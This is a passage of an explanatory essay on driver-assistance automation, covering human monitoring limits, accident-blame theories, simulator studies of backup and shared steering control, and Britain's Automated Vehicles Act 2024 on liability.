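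Taking over requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator changes a process smoothly with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and corrects repeatedly. After months of watching a machine, the experienced operator may perform like a novice. The operator also has to take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to act at once can use only minimal information. Drivers have the same problem on a scale of seconds. The Delft participants knew the lanes after three seconds but were still learning the speeds after 12.

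Bainbridge called it "humanly impossible" to monitor for unlikely faults for more than about half an hour. Her claim goes further than Mackworth's results, in which people still caught about three in four signals after the first half-hour. But missing one in four would be far too many for a driver who is the only protection against a crash. Bainbridge added that making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Driver monitoring that checks for a hand on the wheel has the same weakness.

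Her proposed remedies depend on how quickly a failure develops. If a process can stop cheaply and safely, it should do so automatically. If operators have several minutes, they can work out what is happening. For failures that leave only seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response "whatever the investment needed". If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she said, the process should not be built. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a machine that compensates for a growing fault can hide the problem until nobody can control it.

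Bainbridge reviewed other people's research and did not test drivers. Plant operators also have training that most car owners lack, but this strengthens her argument when it is applied to cars. She thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators would get so little practice. However, making the supervisor's job harder does not necessarily cause more crashes overall, because failures can become rare enough to outweigh the supervisor's worse performance, as in the invented example in the previous section.

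### Looking behind the last mistake

Several safety researchers have argued that investigators should look beyond the person closest to the accident. The psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, with an accident happening when the holes line up. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations* explains that he divided the holes into active failures, such as mistakes by front-line workers, and latent failures, such as poor management decisions or flawed design. A driver who overlooks a stationary car commits an active failure. Ford's decision to make its cruise control ignore such cars at motorway speeds, which left the driver as the only defence, could count as a latent failure.

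Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems* that an accident can happen without any component failing. She treats accidents as failures to enforce safety constraints, which are limits on what the whole system may do. Uber's software worked as designed when it waited one second before responding to an emergency. Uber had also arranged for Volvo's emergency braking to be off. An investigator looking for a broken part would find none in either case, but could identify a missing constraint, such as a rule that the car must never wait for an operator who has had no warning.

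Leveson also explains why investigations so often end with an operator. Investigators work backwards from the accident and have to stop somewhere. They tend to stop at a familiar kind of event, a departure from a standard, something they know how to fix or a politically acceptable explanation. She cites the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who observed that it is hard to continue tracing causes "through" a human. For example, American forces shot down a helicopter over Iraq in 1994. In the official account, its pilots appeared to have stayed on the wrong radio frequency by mistake, but another account revealed that their commander had told them to stay on it.

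MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Reasons for Accidents* gives another of Leveson's examples. Over seven years in the late nineteenth century, about 16,000 American railway workers died and 170,000 suffered disabling injuries while coupling trains. Managers blamed worker error until the government banned coupling by hand. The workers may well have made mistakes, but coupling by hand required them to stand where a mistake could kill them.

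Sidney Dekker, another safety researcher, regards human error as a symptom of problems elsewhere in a system. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, contrast "work-as-imagined", the job as designers and managers picture it, with "work-as-done", the job as people actually do it. People adapt to fill the gap, so making them behave uniformly can remove the flexibility that keeps the system working. The paper describes anaesthetic teams who had to reconfigure a new monitor before every heart operation to get a usable display. In driver assistance, work-as-imagined is a driver who watches constantly and acts at once, while work-as-done includes Volvo's participants waiting to see whether the car would brake.

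Hollnagel and Dekker defend flexibility by arguing that breaking a rule can be safer than following it in a situation nobody foresaw, but reading messages at the wheel is not that kind of adaptation. They also want to keep variation within acceptable limits, so somebody still has to decide what those limits are.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system over which he or she had only limited control. The nearest operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The term applies most clearly to the Chinese driver who got control back 10 metres behind a lorry. It applies less well to somebody who had time to act but chose to watch television, since that person had control and gave it up.

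### The case for blaming drivers

Drivers do misuse these systems, often knowingly. Reuters' *Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety, survey finds* (July 2026) reported a survey of more than 1,000 transport specialists in ten countries. Thirty per cent named misunderstanding or misuse of driver assistance as the leading source of safety problems. Asked separately about how people interact with their cars, 24 per cent pointed to distracting in-car features.

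Carmakers also warn their customers. After Walter Huang died in a Tesla on Autopilot in California in 2018, Tesla argued that liability depends on a "broken promise" and that it had not broken one. It said Huang knew the system was imperfect, had received several warnings and could only have crashed if he was not watching the road. On this view, an adult who accepts a clear condition in return for convenience and then ignores it should be held responsible for the result. Other road users never accepted the risk.

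Somebody also has to be legally answerable. If every crash has a dozen contributing factors, each party can blame the others and the victim may get nothing. The threat of punishment may also persuade drivers to put their phones away. Careless drivers would have less reason to watch the road if they could always blame the car.

These are good reasons for holding some drivers responsible, but they do not show how the next car should be designed. The survey collected opinions, not crash records, and Brembo, an Italian brake maker, paid for it. "Misunderstanding" and "misuse" also need different remedies. Two-thirds of the same specialists said advertising overstates what the systems can do, which makes manufacturers partly responsible for the misunderstanding.

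Brembo's research chief told Reuters that makers need to explain the systems properly to users. That would help drivers who don't know the systems' limits, but it would probably not be enough. On Volvo's test track, 16 of the 60 drivers who had received training still hit the obstacle.

Canellas and Haga reply to Tesla's argument with a legal test of foreseeability, under which a designer may be liable if scientists already knew of a systematic link between the kind of accident that occurred and a precaution the designer did not take. They argue that nearly 70 years of research on automation had established such a link before Huang died. A warning in the manual shows that the company foresaw inattention, so it cannot claim that inattention was a surprise. Under their test, a driver who misuses the product can still be at fault, even if the company foresaw the misuse.

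If somebody must be held answerable for a crash, it does not have to be the driver. Leveson calls blame a legal or moral concept, not an engineering one. She notes that lawyers and insurers often oversimplify the causes of accidents to establish liability, which may depend on who can afford to pay or on what behaviour public policy aims to discourage. The Benavides jury divided the compensation between the driver and Tesla. A court could also make a driver pay all the compensation while a regulator requires the company to change every car.

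Deterrence works best on choices that people make in advance, such as starting a film or fooling the driver-monitoring system. It cannot shorten the time it takes to judge another car's speed, and it is unlikely to stop a driver's mind from wandering. In the experiment with rare road hazards, telling people beforehand that they were likely to miss some made no significant difference. Drivers also already risk being killed in a crash. A small penalty after every lapse, such as losing the assistance for the rest of the trip, may change their habits more than a severe penalty that follows only the rare crash.

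Deterrence applies to companies too. If the driver is always held liable, a manufacturer saves money by not fixing a warning that comes late. Punishment can also keep information from investigators. Uber dismissed Adam Caplinger after he reported himself for using his phone, which gave his colleagues a reason to keep quiet about their own lapses.

### Designing out the quick rescue

The most direct remedy is never to depend on a person for a response within seconds. A manufacturer can do this by limiting the car's speed to what its sensors and brakes can handle without help. If the sensors reliably detect a stationary object at distance *D*, the highest safe speed *v* satisfies

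*v* × *t* + *v*² / 2*a* = *D*

where *t* is the delay before braking and *a* the deceleration. Take an invented car with a detection range of 80 metres and braking of 8 m/s². The driver in the last two rows relies entirely on the car's alert.

| Who brakes | Delay | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|
| The car | 0.5 s | 115 km/h |
| Average driver after a takeover request | 2.7 s | 73 km/h |
| A driver slower than 19 in 20 of the invented group used earlier | 5.8 s | 44 km/h |

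The same sensors therefore allow a car that brakes by itself to travel more than twice as fast as one that has to wait for a slow driver. UN Regulation 157 uses an automatic response for sudden hazards, which Bainbridge also recommended for fast failures. The disadvantages are cost and false alarms. Ford and Uber both held back automatic braking partly because unnecessary hard braking is dangerous too. A car that cannot tell a lorry from a road sign therefore cannot safely brake for both.

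### Letting the person drive

Another approach reverses the roles, so the person drives and the machine steps in. Automatic emergency braking already works this way. In *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control* (2020), Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues tested a more ambitious version that took over steering and speed when eye tracking indicated that the driver was distracted.

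At Delft, 91 students used a desktop simulator while doing a memory task on a laptop beside it. Some supervised driver assistance, with or without a hand on the wheel. Others drove with one of four kinds of backup, and the rest drove without automation. Each drive lasted less than three minutes and included a fallen tree, which appeared about five seconds ahead, and a stalled motorcycle, which appeared about two seconds ahead. The driver assistance could not detect either obstacle.

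People who supervised failed to respond to 16 of 52 hazards (31 per cent), while people with a backup failed to notice or try to avoid 3 of 102 (3 per cent). Those with a backup also spent less time distracted, 54 per cent compared with 75 per cent. Having a hand on the wheel seemed to help supervisors with the tree. Two of 13 with a hand on the wheel did nothing, compared with 10 of 13 without. Volvo's experiments found no such benefit, but Volvo's drivers were mostly watching the road, while these students were busy with a task.

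But the backup did not prevent crashes. Drivers using it hit the obstacle in 45 of 102 encounters, while drivers without automation had no collisions in 24 encounters. Cabrall and colleagues attribute 19 of the collisions to drivers who tried to avoid the obstacle but could not regain control, and 18 to technical faults. Because of a programming error, drivers had to look at the road for four seconds instead of the intended two before regaining control, which was too long with the motorcycle two seconds away.

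The 31 and 3 per cent are also not quite comparable, because they were measured differently. For supervisors, the researchers inspected steering and brake recordings. For drivers with a backup, an experimenter watched and judged whether they were trying to avoid the obstacle. In five more collisions in this second group, the experimenter did not record whether the driver was aware of the obstacle. Those five cases are too few to explain the difference between the two percentages, but the percentages measure engagement, and the collisions are the better measure of safety.

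Two of the four backups took over whenever the driver looked away for too long. The other two also required the car to be heading off the road or towards another road user. This second condition cut the time under automatic control from 56 to 17 per cent, and drivers preferred it. Cabrall and colleagues conclude from time spent off the road and the drivers' own ratings that it did not harm safety. But the backups with the second condition had 33 crashes in 50 encounters, compared with 12 in 52 for those that relied on gaze alone.

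They also tried hiding the backup from drivers so that nobody would rely on it, and found no clear benefit or harm in such short drives. Hollnagel and Dekker illustrate the risks of secrecy with the Boeing 737 MAX, whose pilots did not know about software that could push the nose down and so could not prepare for it. Two of the aircraft crashed. Drivers need to be able to override a system easily if it can take control of the car, which is hard if they do not know it is there.

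### Sharing the wheel

In shared control, the driver and the automation steer together, and each can detect the other's force through the wheel. The driver stays involved and can sense what the car is about to do. A recent experiment in research on "meaningful human control" compared this with traded control, in which the driver and the automation take turns steering.

*Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) traces that idea to the debate about automated weapons, where people feared that nobody would be responsible for an unlawful killing. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven later proposed two conditions. The tracking condition requires an automated system to respond to the relevant people's reasons for acting. The tracing condition requires that responsibility for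 what the system does can be traced to at least one person. Later researchers added that this person must be aware of the responsibility and that people must have both the authority and the ability to control the outcome. For example, a driver who gets control back 10 metres behind a lorry has the authority to control the outcome but lacks the ability to do so.

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, tested whether measurements of driving reveal how much control and responsibility people feel. Twenty-four people wearing virtual reality headsets overtook slower traffic on a simulated country road. The car kept to 50 km/h, and participants could only steer. Each person drove once without automation, four times with shared control and four times with traded control. In every automated drive, the car steered towards a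 motorcyclist without warning and would have hit the rider if the driver had done nothing. The researchers had told participants that the system might cause collisions and that they would have to step in. After each drive, participants rated statements such as "I felt responsible for the driving task" from 1 to 10.

With shared control, drivers responded faster, used less force on the wheel and kept a longer minimum time to collision with the motorcyclist. The time to collision is the fairest comparison, because George and colleagues defined the start of a response differently for the two kinds of control.

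The links between behaviour and feelings were much weaker. George and colleagues predicted 15 links and confirmed one, which was that drivers felt the car understood them less when they and the car steered against each other. If no links existed and the tests were independent, 15 tests at the usual threshold would still have a 54 per cent chance of producing at least one false positive. The confirmed link is strong enough to remain significant after correcting for the number of tests. But the car followed a fixed path and understood nothing, so a manufacturer could tune the steering to make drivers feel that the car was cooperating with them when it was not.

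Contrary to the predictions, drivers who reacted more slowly to the failure tended to feel more in control. This result would not remain statistically significant after the same correction and may be due to chance. If it is real, a driver's sense of control is a poor measure of safety. In written comments, many participants disliked a wheel that resisted them, much as NHTSA objected to Autopilot's resistance to small corrections. Some also felt less responsible on monotonous stretches.

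George and colleagues call their results preliminary because the participants were few, young and mostly from one university. The experiment also had no long, uneventful drives, so it cannot show whether sharing the wheel keeps people alert for an hour.

### Waiting for confirmation

A car could also keep control until the driver shows they are ready to take over, as some Chinese owners want and Regulation 157 partly requires. This would prevent a hand-back to someone who is asleep or looking at a phone. It works only if the car can continue safely while it waits, or stop by itself, so it cannot help once the system is already unable to track the road.

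The check also covers only what sensors can measure, and they cannot measure whether the driver understands the traffic. A gradual handover, with the car ready to take control back, would catch some of the resulting mistakes.

| Design | Who handles a sudden hazard | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No reliance on a quick rescue | The car | Expensive sensors, false alarms or lower speeds |
| Machine as backup | The driver, then the car | Conflict over who has control |
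| Shared control | Both | Little evidence from long drives |
| Hand-back after confirmation | The car, until the driver is ready | Cannot check what the driver understands |

Designs that remove the need for a driver to intervene quickly have the strongest support, because they do not depend on changing how people see or react. The other designs could still reduce the number of emergencies or help a driver who has time to respond.

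### Changing who is liable

Liability rules can give companies a reason to choose the safer design. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does this by requiring a company to take responsibility for the driving of each car that the government has authorised as self-driving. The person in the driver's seat, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge", generally cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance.

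If the car needs the driver to take over, it must allow enough time to prepare and must deal safely with a driver who does not respond. The driver's immunity ends when that time runs out, so a driver who ignores the request can still be at fault. Under an earlier law from 2018, the insurer pays the victim first, so the victim does not have to wait for a dispute about software to be settled. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else responsible.

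The 2024 Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to find out how to reduce risk, not to establish liability. It restricts marketing that could make people think a car can drive itself when it cannot, which addresses the complaint from specialists that advertising overstated these systems.

Much of this depends on detailed regulations. The immunity covers only cars that can drive safely without a person watching, so drivers using driver assistance don't get it. If such a system switched off 10 metres behind a lorry on a British motorway, the driver would be legally in charge of the car throughout.
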